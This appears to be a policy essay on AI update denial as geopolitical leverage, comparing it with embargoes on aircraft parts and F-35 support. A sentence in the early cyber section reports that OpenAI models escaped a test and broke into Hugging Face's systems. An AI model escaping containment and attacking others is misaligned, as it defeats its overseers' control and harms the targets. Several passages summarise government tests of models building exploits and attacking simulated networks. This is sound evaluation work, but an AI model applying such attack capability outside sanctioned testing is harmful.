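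Stronger opponents are a more serious problem, especially in cyber defence. Woodward and Rogoyski cite tests in which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had models attack a simulated company network. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one eighteen months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. A company that left its defences unchanged in that time became much cheaper to attack.

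Newer models also help defenders. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, according to Anthropic. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, then got early access to the stronger Mythos Preview. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla may also have put more people on the work, so the model may not account for the whole increase.

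A country without Mythos still benefits from those repairs, because Mozilla sends them to Firefox users everywhere. But nobody would be using Mythos to check its own pension software. Each published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a test in which Z.ai's newer open-weight model, GLM-5.3, turned Firefox repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Stronger models can do this to more kinds of software. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built eight complete attacks from 21 repairs to the core of Windows, although Microsoft does not publish that code.

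A country can reduce this danger without new AI by installing security fixes faster. Woodward and Rogoyski note that basic security failings still account for most successful break-ins. An older model can also help with defence. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But Hugging Face employs many AI specialists, and a provincial hospital with the same model might have done much worse.

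In trade, the relative loss depends on how much of a product's cost AI can replace. Suppose software firms in Porto and Toronto both charge €100 for a job, and a new model available only in Toronto cuts the price there to €70. The Porto firm loses customers even though it works as well as it did last year. But if AI can replace only a tenth of the cost of making a ceramic tile, even a perfect model would cut the tile's price by no more than a tenth. Leicht's fear of a permanent periphery therefore applies sooner to countries that sell software or financial services than to those that sell tiles.

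### When the supplier retires the old version

A country can keep running a model whose weights it has downloaded, but it loses access to a model it uses over the internet if the developer stops running it. Old versions take up chips that could serve newer ones, and Anthropic may retire its models with as little as 60 days' notice.

Suppose Washington bars a country from all new Claude models on 1 January. On 1 June, Anthropic announces that it will retire, for ordinary commercial reasons, the last version the country may use. Access could end on 31 July. The country would then have no Claude model, even though nobody in Washington had ordered a shutdown.

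Microsoft's cloud customers could face the same problem, while those running Google's models on their own disconnected machines would normally have a year's notice.

Retiring an old model partly answers the objection that a missing upgrade is too vague a loss to force a concession, because once the developer announces a date, the government knows what it will lose and when. Sixty days' notice is also only a third of the time the Pentagon gave itself to stop using Claude. A supplier state could even offer to keep the old version running in return for a concession, though the developer would have to set aside chips for it.

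### How fast the leading models improve

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a widely used measure of their progress. It pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the model's 50 per cent time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours, though it usually finishes several times faster than the person would.

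Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Public models had by then reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that pace, the gap between a leading model and an older one is

gap in task length = 2^(months behind ÷ 3.6)

Suppose a country has a model with a 27-hour horizon when Washington stops supplying new ones. After 12 months without updates, the gap is 2^(12/3.6), or about 10 times. The leading models would handle tasks of about 270 hours, compared with 27 for the country's model. If the country can switch to a supplier that trails the leaders by four months, the gap is at most 2^(4/3.6), or about 2.2 times. If the supplier trails by eight months, the gap is at most about 4.7 times.

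| What the country uses after 12 months | Gap to the leading models | Task length it can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Its old model | 10 times | 27 hours |
| A supplier 8 months behind | 4.7 times | 58 hours |
| A supplier 4 months behind | 2.2 times | 126 hours |

With either supplier, the country would have a better model than when the dispute began, so it would lose ground only relative to others. The gap would also stop growing. After two years, a country still using the old model would be about 100 times behind, while one that had switched to a supplier that stayed four months behind would be only 2.2 times behind. A supplier state therefore gains little by withholding models for much longer than the alternative supplier's lag, unless the target cannot switch.

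Switching to a slower supplier does not help a country facing short delays. A country that gets each American model two months late is about 1.5 times behind, and relying on a supplier four months behind would widen the gap. The United States might therefore be able to impose a two-month delay on an ally indefinitely without driving it away.

Switching also takes time and money. If a government needed six months, as the Pentagon expected to, the gap would reach about 3.2 times before the new supplier brought it down to 2.2. Staff would have to reconnect other systems, test the new model and rewrite instructions tuned for the old one. A government that had already connected a second model would avoid most of this.

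### What the example leaves out

If a country's AI model can only do tasks a tenth as long, the country's income does not shrink in proportion. METR's tasks are mostly programming, machine learning and cyber security, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR warns that most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score, and its earlier studies found that models did worse on messier tasks. The November update included some work that needed more judgement. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

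Progress on ordinary work may also be slower. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) with data on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated task lengths are 33 times those that models handled at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. A constant error would cancel out when comparing two models, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If progress on ordinary work is similarly slow, a year without updates would leave an office much less than ten times behind.

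The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. If that margin also applies to the November figure, the gap after a year would be about 8- to 13-fold.

The practical meaning of a tenfold gap is harder to judge, because it depends on how long the tasks are. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Since leading models now handle tasks well beyond 30 minutes, a tenfold gap today is a larger difference in ability than it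 was when they handled tasks only a few minutes long.

### How far behind the alternatives are

A country that is denied American models needs the best alternative that Washington cannot withhold. For now, that is usually a Chinese open-weight model, which carries its own political risks.

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Open-weight models* that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The May estimate uses an index that combines many tests into one score. The best open models were about 8 points behind on this index, which Epoch AI compares with the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the lag looks about twice as long when measured by OpenAI's progress.

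The scores are also imprecise. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored about 152 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5 from August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from that November. Its margin of error ran from 148 to 159, which covers nearly all the leading American models of the preceding eight months. People could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the figure in the worked example should be four months or eight.

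The newest general estimate is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, which would mean that closed models could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long. Amazon's Ergo, also open-weight, was 177 days behind. A country that distrusted Chinese models could download Ergo, but the US government might stop Amazon from publishing its successor.

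About six months earlier, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) had extended a line through past data to project that the lag would reach zero around 3 December. Raschka's figure for that day shows how unreliable such extrapolations can be.

Measuring a lag in months can also hide how far ahead the newest model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 matched a version of GPT that was 3.4 months old. Both scored about 51 on the index used, but the newly released Fable 5 scored 60. A country that had just lost access to Fable 5 would have cared more about the nine-point gap than about the 3.4 months.

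### The lag in cyber security

The alternatives are generally further behind in cyber security, where having the newest model probably matters most. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier when tested on 70 short security tasks. On simulated multi-step attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. However, AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

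Estimates of how far a model lags can differ by months depending on the test. AISI found DeepSeek's V4-Pro about five months behind on its short tasks, but the model did worse on a long simulated attack than a closed model seven months older. FutureSearch reports that CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, put V4-Pro eight months behind.

In July 2026 the two governments jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, then the newest Chinese contender. The UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment tested whether it could build attacks from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 per cent. But it never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes on the target's machine. The best American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

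The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so six and seven times.

These results were preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers could run only some of their usual tests, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from the V8 test alone. The simulated network had no defenders or security tools. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure everything they could do. An ordinary customer abroad gets those models with the safeguards on, so it would lose less than the comparison suggests. A power company that had the less restricted Mythos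 5 would lose more.

The assessment also exposes a weakness in the worked example, in which ability grows smoothly. Kimi K3 could not carry out the most serious kind of attack at all, while the American models could. A defender using such a model might be unable to find out whether a flaw is dangerous, however many times it ran the model.

That gap may have closed quickly. GLM-5.3 appeared in August, and Lee's test with it in October produced working attacks on Firefox. The model could use the repairs to locate the flaws, and Firefox does not use V8, so the tests are not directly comparable. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at turning flaws into attacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combined many such tests and put GLM-5.3 six to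 seven months behind the leading closed models in October. At METR's pace, that is a gap of about 3.2 to 3.8 times.

Commercial work may be less sensitive to the lag. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion. If so, a software firm that lost access to Claude could get much of what it had been paying for from an open model. Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the Claude models it compared and $46 with GLM-5.2. A customer could spend the savings on more attempts, though that helps only if the model can sometimes do the task.

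### Whether the lag will grow or shrink

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. More chips let a developer train larger models and run more experiments, which is a good reason to expect the lag to grow. Epoch's general estimate of the lag has risen from three months to four, which also suggests that it is growing, although the change is small compared with the uncertainty.

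The best AI systems may also be speeding up the work of the companies that own them. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but cited no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). If only the leading companies gain from this acceleration, their rivals will fall further behind.

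When progress speeds up, the same lag in months leaves a larger gap. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, a supplier four months behind would leave a 4.7-fold gap, the same as an eight-month lag leaves today. A government that planned around a fixed number of months could therefore find that its alternative had become much worse even though the lag had not grown.

The main argument for a shorter lag is that copying is easier than discovering. A developer that uses distillation, training its model on a stronger one's answers, can skip much of the trial and error. But it cannot start until it has access to the stronger model, and it then needs time to collect answers and train. Distillation alone can therefore shorten the lag but is unlikely to remove it.

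Distillation also copies only what appears in the stronger model's outputs. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trailed so far behind in building attacks. One plausible reason is that American models normally refuse such requests, which leaves a copier with few examples to learn from. If so, skills that any paying customer can use would spread within months, while those that developers reserve for selected partners would spread more slowly.

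Withholding an American model from everyone abroad can add to the leverage over a dependent state, because it also makes the model harder for Chinese developers to copy. The state would lose the American model, and the Chinese alternative might improve more slowly. Withholding the model from one small country would not slow Chinese developers, because they could still use it elsewhere.

But rivals can improve without copying. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by having it attempt attacks in controlled environments, where a computer can check whether they worked. Developers with enough chips can use the same method for programming and mathematics. Distillation may matter more for work that a computer cannot easily check, such as legal advice, where good examples are expensive to produce.

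## Aircraft parts and fighter support

An aircraft wears out, unlike a downloaded AI model, so its owner needs parts and technical help from the supplier long after delivery. For decades, governments have withheld both from other countries' fleets, and those cases show what happens when a customer keeps a machine but loses the supplier's support.

### Why an aircraft needs constant supply

Some parts have a fixed life. The discs that spin inside a jet engine weaken a little on every flight, so the manufacturer sets a maximum number of flights, after which the airline must replace a disc even if it looks perfect. A disc approved for 20,000 flights lasts about 11 years on a jet that makes five short trips a day. An airline with discs of every age and no way to buy more would have to retire about 9 per cent of its original stock each year.

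Airlines also depend on documents and data. A part counts as airworthy only if its papers trace it to an approved factory or workshop. Mechanics work from manuals that the manufacturer keeps revising, and airlines have to replace the cockpit navigation database every 28 days. A government can tell its own airlines to ignore some of these rules, but foreign airports and insurers may then refuse the aircraft.

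Faults that nobody knew about when an airline bought its aircraft are the hardest to prepare for. In 2023 the American company RTX, whose subsidiary Pratt & Whitney makes engines for many Airbus A320neo jets, found a "rare condition" in the metal of some engine parts, according to The Moscow Times' *Half of Russia’s Airbus A320neo Fleet Grounded Amid Engine Problems, Sanctions* (2024). Airlines had to remove and inspect engines much earlier than planned. An airline could hardly have prepared by stockpiling parts, because it also needed new instructions from the manufacturer. A newly discovered security flaw in an AI system puts its users in a similar position.

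Refusing to supply parts resembles update denial at first, because every aircraft can still fly the next morning, but it eventually grounds aircraft already in service, as remote disablement does.

### Iran's airlines

The United States began restricting trade with Iran after the 1979 revolution and the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. For most of the next four decades, Iranian airlines could not buy new Western jets or get parts from the manufacturers. The restrictions covered Airbus as well as Boeing, because Airbus jets contain enough American components to need a US licence. The airlines flew old aircraft, bought used ones through intermediaries and learned to do repairs that most countries leave to the manufacturer. In 2015, for example, the Iranian airline Mahan Air obtained several used Airbus jets through an airline in Iraq.

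Aircraft parts also became a reward in nuclear bargaining. Under an interim agreement in November 2013, Iran froze parts of its nuclear programme and the United States agreed, among other things, to license parts that Iranian airliners needed to fly safely. The full agreement took effect in January 2016. The national airline, Iran Air, then ordered about 200 new aircraft from Airbus, Boeing and ATR, a European maker of propeller aircraft. It received only 16, because President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and the Treasury revoked the sellers' licences.

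Iran limited its nuclear programme, but sanctions on its oil and banks cost it far more than the lack of aircraft, so the aviation restrictions explain little of that decision. When the sanctions returned in 2018, Iran refused Trump's terms, and the following year it began to exceed the agreement's nuclear limits. Other buyers also learned from the brief opening that an American licence can be withdrawn between the order and the delivery.

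### Russia since 2022

Western governments banned sales of aircraft, parts and maintenance to Russia soon after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Russian airlines kept hundreds of jets leased from foreign companies and registered them in Russia. This left them with a large, fairly modern fleet and no authorised supplier.

Most of Russia's airline fleet was still flying four years later. Meduza's *Nearly 20% of Russian airline fleets grounded this summer* (2026) reports a count by the Russian business newspaper Kommersant covering the country's 11 largest airlines, which carry more than 90 per cent of its passengers. In June 2026, 130 of their 673 aircraft, or 19.3 per cent, were out of service. Experts consider about 10 per cent normal, so about 63 more aircraft than usual were grounded, or 9 per cent of the fleet. A fleet with no source of new engine discs could lose that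 share in one year. Russian airlines must therefore have found many parts, or flown with fewer replacements than the rules require.

The damage is very uneven across airlines. The state-controlled Aeroflot group had grounded 37 of its 349 aircraft, and its low-cost airline Pobeda was flying all 42 of its Boeing 737s. S7, the largest private airline, had grounded 33 of 104. The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026) explains that airlines with more of the newer Western jets have struggled most to get engines and support.

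The A320neo accounts for much of S7's trouble. By November 2024 Russian airlines had grounded 34 of their 66 jets of this family, or about 52 per cent, including 31 of S7's 39. Sanctions are only part of the cause, because the engine fault affected airlines everywhere. *Urgent action needed to ease engine MRO bottlenecks*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, reports that groundings of aircraft with this type of engine peaked in March 2025 at 648, or 28 per cent of the world's total. The Russian and worldwide counts come from different months and cover slightly different aircraft, but they suggest that being cut off from the manufacturer nearly doubled the share of jets grounded.

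UNITED24 Media's *Sanctions ground over a third of Russia’s long-haul passenger planes* reports that 17 of Aeroflot's 59 wide-body aircraft were under maintenance, some for more than a year. The outlet is Ukrainian and has a clear interest in showing that sanctions work, though it took these figures from The Moscow Times.

Russian airlines have tried several workarounds, including buying parts through companies in third countries. Odessa Journal's *A collapse is expected in Russia’s passenger air transportation market* reports that Ukraine's foreign intelligence service thinks this has raised maintenance costs by 38 per cent. That estimate needs caution, because the same report puts half of Russia's whole Airbus fleet on the ground, apparently by applying the A320neo figure to every Airbus. Airlines have also stripped some jets to repair others. Iranian workshops, which had to learn repair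 skills under sanctions, now sell landing gear repairs to Russian airlines but have had less success with engines. UNITED24 Media's *Russian airlines face mounting risk after five engine breakdowns* describes Ural Airlines' plan to keep its A320s flying beyond 96,000 hours with work done at a centre that Airbus has not certified.

Foreign airlines could also fly the routes. The Moscow Times (2025) reported in August that an Egyptian and a Philippine airline had asked to use the grounded Airbuses. By October 2026 Moscow was asking Vietnam to rent it aircraft with crews and maintenance. Tescan (2026) reports in *Rusia a cerut unei mici țări asiatice să-i închirieze avioane* that Ethiopia had already refused a similar request. Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026) notes that the Vietnamese aircraft would be Airbus or Boeing jets. Vietnamese airlines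 would therefore risk secondary sanctions, which punish companies in third countries for dealing with a sanctioned one.

Home production has been slow because Russian aircraft contained foreign parts too. The Superjet, a regional jet, had an engine that Russian and French companies built together. Meduza's *Aeroflot fears Superjet fleet will shrink without state help replacing engines* (2026) cites an estimate of 2.1 to 2.3 billion roubles to fit Russian engines to each jet. Refitting all of the about 160 in service would cost roughly 340 to 370 billion roubles, and industry sources doubt that the factory can make enough engines. Euronews' *Russia plans ticket fee to bankroll struggling aircraft industry* (2026) reports that in November the government was planning a fee on air tickets to support aircraft makers. The United States exploited the same weakness in China's C919 airliner in 2025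 by suspending engine exports for it.

UNITED24 Media's *Russian civil aviation faces major crisis* cites the head of Russia's aviation regulator, who said it had suspended more than 480 aircraft between 2023 and 2025 until their operators fixed defects. That is nearly half of the country's fleet. In June 2026 the regulator grounded three of the nine aircraft of Azur Air, a charter airline, after inspecting the inside of their engines, according to Charter 97's *Russia's Largest Charter Airline Has A Third Of Its Fleet Out* (2026). These suspensions are evidence that aircraft are wearing out, but also that inspectors still ground unsafe ones. Without comparable figures from before 2022, nobody can say how much more dangerous flying in Russia has become.

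Experts told Kommersant that having a third of the fleet grounded was "not a bad result" for an industry nearly five years into sanctions. Aeroflot plans to keep its short-haul Boeings and Airbuses until 2030–35 (ch-aviation, *Aeroflot to retain Boeing, Airbus narrowbodies until 2030-35*). Russia was still fighting in Ukraine in the autumn of 2026, and it is hard to imagine any government abandoning a major war because it lost a tenth of its airliners.

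### Belavia and the prisoners in Belarus

The clearest exchange of aircraft support for a political concession took place in Minsk. The United States had cut off Belavia, the Belarusian state airline, from American parts after Belarus let Russian troops invade Ukraine from its territory. On 11 September 2025, an American envoy, John Coale, told the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, that the United States was lifting its sanctions on Belavia. The airline could again have its Boeing jets serviced and buy parts for them. Belarus released 52 prisoners the same day, including journalists and opposition figures.

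More than three years had passed since the first American restrictions. Besides the shortage of parts, Belavia had been shut out of European Union airspace since 2021. Lukashenko also wanted better relations with Washington for their own sake. In December 2025 he freed another 123 prisoners when the United States eased sanctions on potash, a fertiliser ingredient that Belarus exports. He was evidently willing to trade prisoners for several kinds of relief, including aircraft parts.

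The release mattered a great deal to the people freed, but Lukashenko gave up little. More than 1,000 political prisoners stayed in jail after the September release, the police could arrest others, and Belarus remained allied with Russia. He also made this concession when Washington offered to restore supply, after years in which the refusal alone had achieved nothing comparable. A state that withholds AI models might similarly get most of its concessions when it offers to supply the models again.

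### Fighter fleets that lost their supplier

Iran received 79 American F-14 fighters before the 1979 revolution, after which the United States stopped supporting them. Iraq invaded in 1980, so Iran felt the shortage of parts almost immediately. It stripped some F-14s to keep others in the air, made simpler parts itself and bought the rest through smugglers. The US Navy retired its own F-14s in 2006, and early the next year the Pentagon stopped selling the leftover parts, which made smuggling harder. Even so, some Iranian F-14s were still flying in the 2020s.

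Iran's need for weapons did give Washington something to trade. In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration secretly sold Iran missiles and missile parts, hoping it would get American hostages in Lebanon freed. Militants released a few hostages and seized others. The sales badly damaged the administration when they became public, and Iran remained hostile.

Pakistan's F-16s are a closer parallel to update denial, because the United States withheld new aircraft from a partner that kept its old ones. American law allowed military sales only if the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush declined to certify this. Pakistan still had most of the 40 F-16s it had received in the 1980s, though spares became scarce. The United States stored another 28 that Pakistan had paid for instead of delivering them.

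The loss lasted more than a decade but did not stop Pakistan's nuclear programme, which had provoked it. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Later that year, Washington agreed to compensate it for the undelivered jets. Pakistan also developed another fighter, the JF-17, with China. The United States resumed F-16 sales to Pakistan in the mid-2000s even though Pakistan had kept its nuclear weapons, mainly because it wanted Pakistani help after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

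Indonesia conceded much faster. In September 1999, army-backed militias were killing civilians in East Timor, which had just voted for independence. President Clinton suspended military ties and arms sales, and within days, before any aircraft had run short of parts, President B. J. Habibie agreed to admit international peacekeepers. Indonesia was recovering from a financial crisis, and foreign governments were also threatening its international loans, which probably worried Habibie more than the military suspension did.

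Indonesia later had trouble keeping its F-16s and Hercules transport aircraft in service, as restrictions on US military sales continued in various forms until 2005. It bought Russian Sukhoi fighters in 2003. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, the United States needed the Hercules fleet to deliver aid, so it supplied parts for aircraft that its own restrictions had made harder to maintain.

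### The F-35 and the missing kill switch

The F-35 is an American stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the US armed forces and 19 foreign partners and customers. In March 2025, many Europeans began to ask whether Washington could switch it off, after President Trump paused military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine. 19FortyFive reports that the pause included technical support for Ukraine's F-16s. The United States resumed its help about a week later, when Ukraine accepted a US proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. This is one of the strongest examples of leverage in the record, because Ukraine was losing soldiers every day and knew what would restore the support. But the pause covered far more than aircraft support, and the loss of intelligence probably hurt Ukraine most.

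A spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt said that an F-35 kill switch was "more than just a rumour". The American office that runs the F-35 programme denied this on 18 March, in a statement quoted in Breaking Defense's *No, there’s no ‘kill switch’* (2025). Belgium's defence chief said he had no sign that one was possible, and the Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could block the aircraft by interfering with its electronics. No evidence for a kill switch has emerged since.

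TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* accepts denials that the jets have a kill switch, but argues that the danger is that the United States could ground a foreign fleet just by ending its support. The article describes how these fleets depend on the United States for parts, a computer network and mission data.

F-35 users share a global pool of spare parts, and The Strategist's *Buddy, can you spare some spares?* explains that the US government owns everything in it. An Australian official told the country's Senate in 2025 that F-35 parts stored in Australia were American goods managed by Lockheed Martin. Consortium News' *Selling Out Australian Sovereignty* (2025), a highly critical article, argues that Washington can therefore send them to another country's war. The official also said that moving them abroad requires an Australian permit, so Australia could presumably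 refuse, though at some risk to its own place in the pool. Many electronic units are also sealed for secrecy, and users must send them to approved workshops for repair.

The network, called ALIS, and its successor, ODIN, order parts and deliver software to the aircraft. They also load mission data files, which describe enemy radars and missiles and help the jet plot the route on which it is hardest to detect. Specialists at an American base prepare these files for most foreign users, who pay the full cost but may not test the data independently outside the United States. Britain asked for its own laboratory for this work and received a final refusal in 2009.

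Mission data are the closest thing in aviation to AI updates. An F-35 with last year's files flies as it did before, but an enemy may have moved or altered its radars since. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security told Breaking Defense that F-35s without updates could fly "but would be much more likely to be shot down". An AI model that defends a bank loses value in the same way when attackers have newer models.

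Israel is the only country known to have escaped most of this dependence. It negotiated the right to install its own software, operate outside the American network and do major maintenance itself, though it still needs foreign parts.

Shortages are common even among users in good standing. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), from the auditors of the US Congress, found that the share of time American F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 per cent in 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025. Air Force officials blamed the latest drop on scarce parts, corrosion work and new jets that arrived unready because of software delays. The programme office now wants an extra $13.7 billion by 2031, about half of it for parts and repair materials, and plans to revise the rules for allocating parts. While parts are scarce, Washington could make an ally wait and plausibly blame the shortage, and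 it would have a good excuse for serving its own air force first.

### What the Dutch government said

The Netherlands has answered these worries in unusual detail, partly because the F-35 is now its only fighter. In March 2025 Gijs Tuinman, the state secretary for defence, told parliament that his ministry knew of no kill switch. He said the Netherlands had full operational sovereignty over its American weapons, except that a US block on spare parts would affect how the Dutch could use them and for how long (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Nordkamp (GroenLinks-PvdA) aan de Minister van Defensie*, 2025).

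That exception amounts to conceding most of what critics such as TWZ had argued. A member of parliament also asked how long Dutch stocks would last without American supply. Tuinman gave no number of days, replying that the armed forces had based the size of the stocks on years of experience with suppliers. He rejected obtaining the source code of the Netherlands' weapons, saying that a licence would be expensive, that American law restricts access, and that his ministry often lacks the expertise to maintain such software. A government that demanded the weights of a closed AI model might face the same three problems.

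In a February 2026 radio interview, Tuinman went further and said that one could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone, meaning that a user could break the manufacturer's locks and install other software. He gave no details. Trevithick (2026), in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, replies that jailbreaking would not help a country get parts and might cause Washington to stop sending them. The country would also have to produce its own mission data.

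Tuinman's better argument was that an F-35 without updates would still be superior to other fighters. He was comparing it with the aircraft the Netherlands could buy instead, while Pettyjohn was thinking of enemy air defences, so the two claims are compatible. After a year without updates, a Dutch pilot could still have the best fighter available in Europe but face a much greater risk of being shot down than before.

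TechSpot's *Dutch defense chief claims F-35 could be jailbroken* also quotes him as saying that the dependence was mutual, because the Americans needed British Rolls-Royce engines. He overstated this, since Pratt & Whitney makes the F-35's engines and Rolls-Royce supplies the lift system for one version of the jet. But European companies make other important components. Withholding them would take a long time to hurt the United States, and would also deplete the shared pool of parts that European air forces rely on.

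His successor, Derk Boswijk, was more cautious. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether a jailbreak was technically possible and whether the purchase contracts allowed one. Boswijk answered neither question in his March reply and said that Tuinman had been discussing a very unlikely situation, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen (FVD) aan de Staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026). In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Boon en Wilders* (2026), two other members asked what the Netherlands would lose economically if the Americans stopped supplying parts and maintenance, and he declined to speculate. He may have thought that discussing the threat publicly would make it more likely. If so, the United States was getting some deference from a dependent ally without asking for it, much as Hirschman's theory predicts.

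Other customers considered leaving the F-35 programme. Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours* reports that Portugal's defence minister feared American limits on "use, maintenance, components", and that Canada began looking at alternatives to most of the 88 jets it had agreed to buy. Canada was still reviewing the purchase in February 2026. Replacing the F-35 is slow for a country that already flies it. Justin Bronk of RUSI estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without it.

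The United States has expelled one country, Turkey, from the F-35 programme. It did so in 2019, mainly because Turkey bought Russian S-400 air-defence missiles, and it withheld jets that Turkey had already paid for. Turkey took the missiles anyway and continued developing its own stealth fighter, the Kaan, which first flew in 2024. In 2025, Turkey was still negotiating its return to the F-35 programme.

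### Which refusals won concessions

| Case | When the loss hurt | How long it lasted | Main workarounds | Change of policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's airlines | Gradually | Decades, with a partial break from 2016 to 2018 | Used jets through intermediaries, home repairs | Nuclear limits, mostly in return for other relief |
| Russia's airlines | Within about two years for the newest jets | Continuing in 2026 | Third-country parts, stripped aircraft | None |
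| Belavia | Unclear | About three years for US parts | Little known | Prisoners freed |
| Iran's F-14s | Almost at once, because of war | More than 40 years | Stripping, smuggling, home-made parts | None that lasted |
| Pakistan's F-16s | At once for new jets, later for spares | More than a decade | A new fighter developed with China | None |
| Indonesia's aircraft | After it had conceded | About six years | Russian fighters | Peacekeepers admitted within days |
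| Turkey's F-35s | At once, for jets it had bought | Since 2019 | Its own stealth fighter | None |
| Ukraine's support in 2025 | Within days | About a week | Little time to find any | Ceasefire proposal accepted |

Withholding parts clearly does harm that can last for decades, but it is much less clear that the harm produces concessions. Indonesia yielded before its aircraft ran short, and Ukraine yielded within days. Iran, Russia and Pakistan endured years of worsening shortages and kept the policies that had led to them. If slow damage made governments give in, the longest cases should have produced the most concessions.

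The size of the demand explains the results better. Lukashenko could free prisoners without endangering his rule, and Ukraine could accept a ceasefire proposal knowing that Russia might reject it. The governments that refused would have had to give up a war, a nuclear programme or a major arms purchase. Indonesia is a partial exception, because admitting peacekeepers meant losing East Timor. But its leaders had little choice once the territory had voted to leave and foreign lenders were threatening to withdraw.

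Drezner's theory that allies concede more than rivals fits only some of these cases. As the theory predicts, Russia and Iran refused to concede and Ukraine conceded. But Turkey, a NATO ally, and Pakistan, a close partner at the time, both refused, while Belarus made its deal as an adversary. Eight cases are too few to settle the matter, especially since the supplier was also applying other pressure in most of them. They do suggest that a supplier state withholding AI models should expect small concessions at most and should state its demands early.

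### How aircraft differ from AI models

The most important difference is that aircraft parts, unlike models, wear out. Without replacement parts, Russia loses the use of airliners even if no other country buys a new one. A ministry with an old downloaded model can keep using it, and mainly falls behind those with newer models. The chips that run the model do eventually fail, so withholding both chips and updates would do damage more like that of an aircraft embargo.

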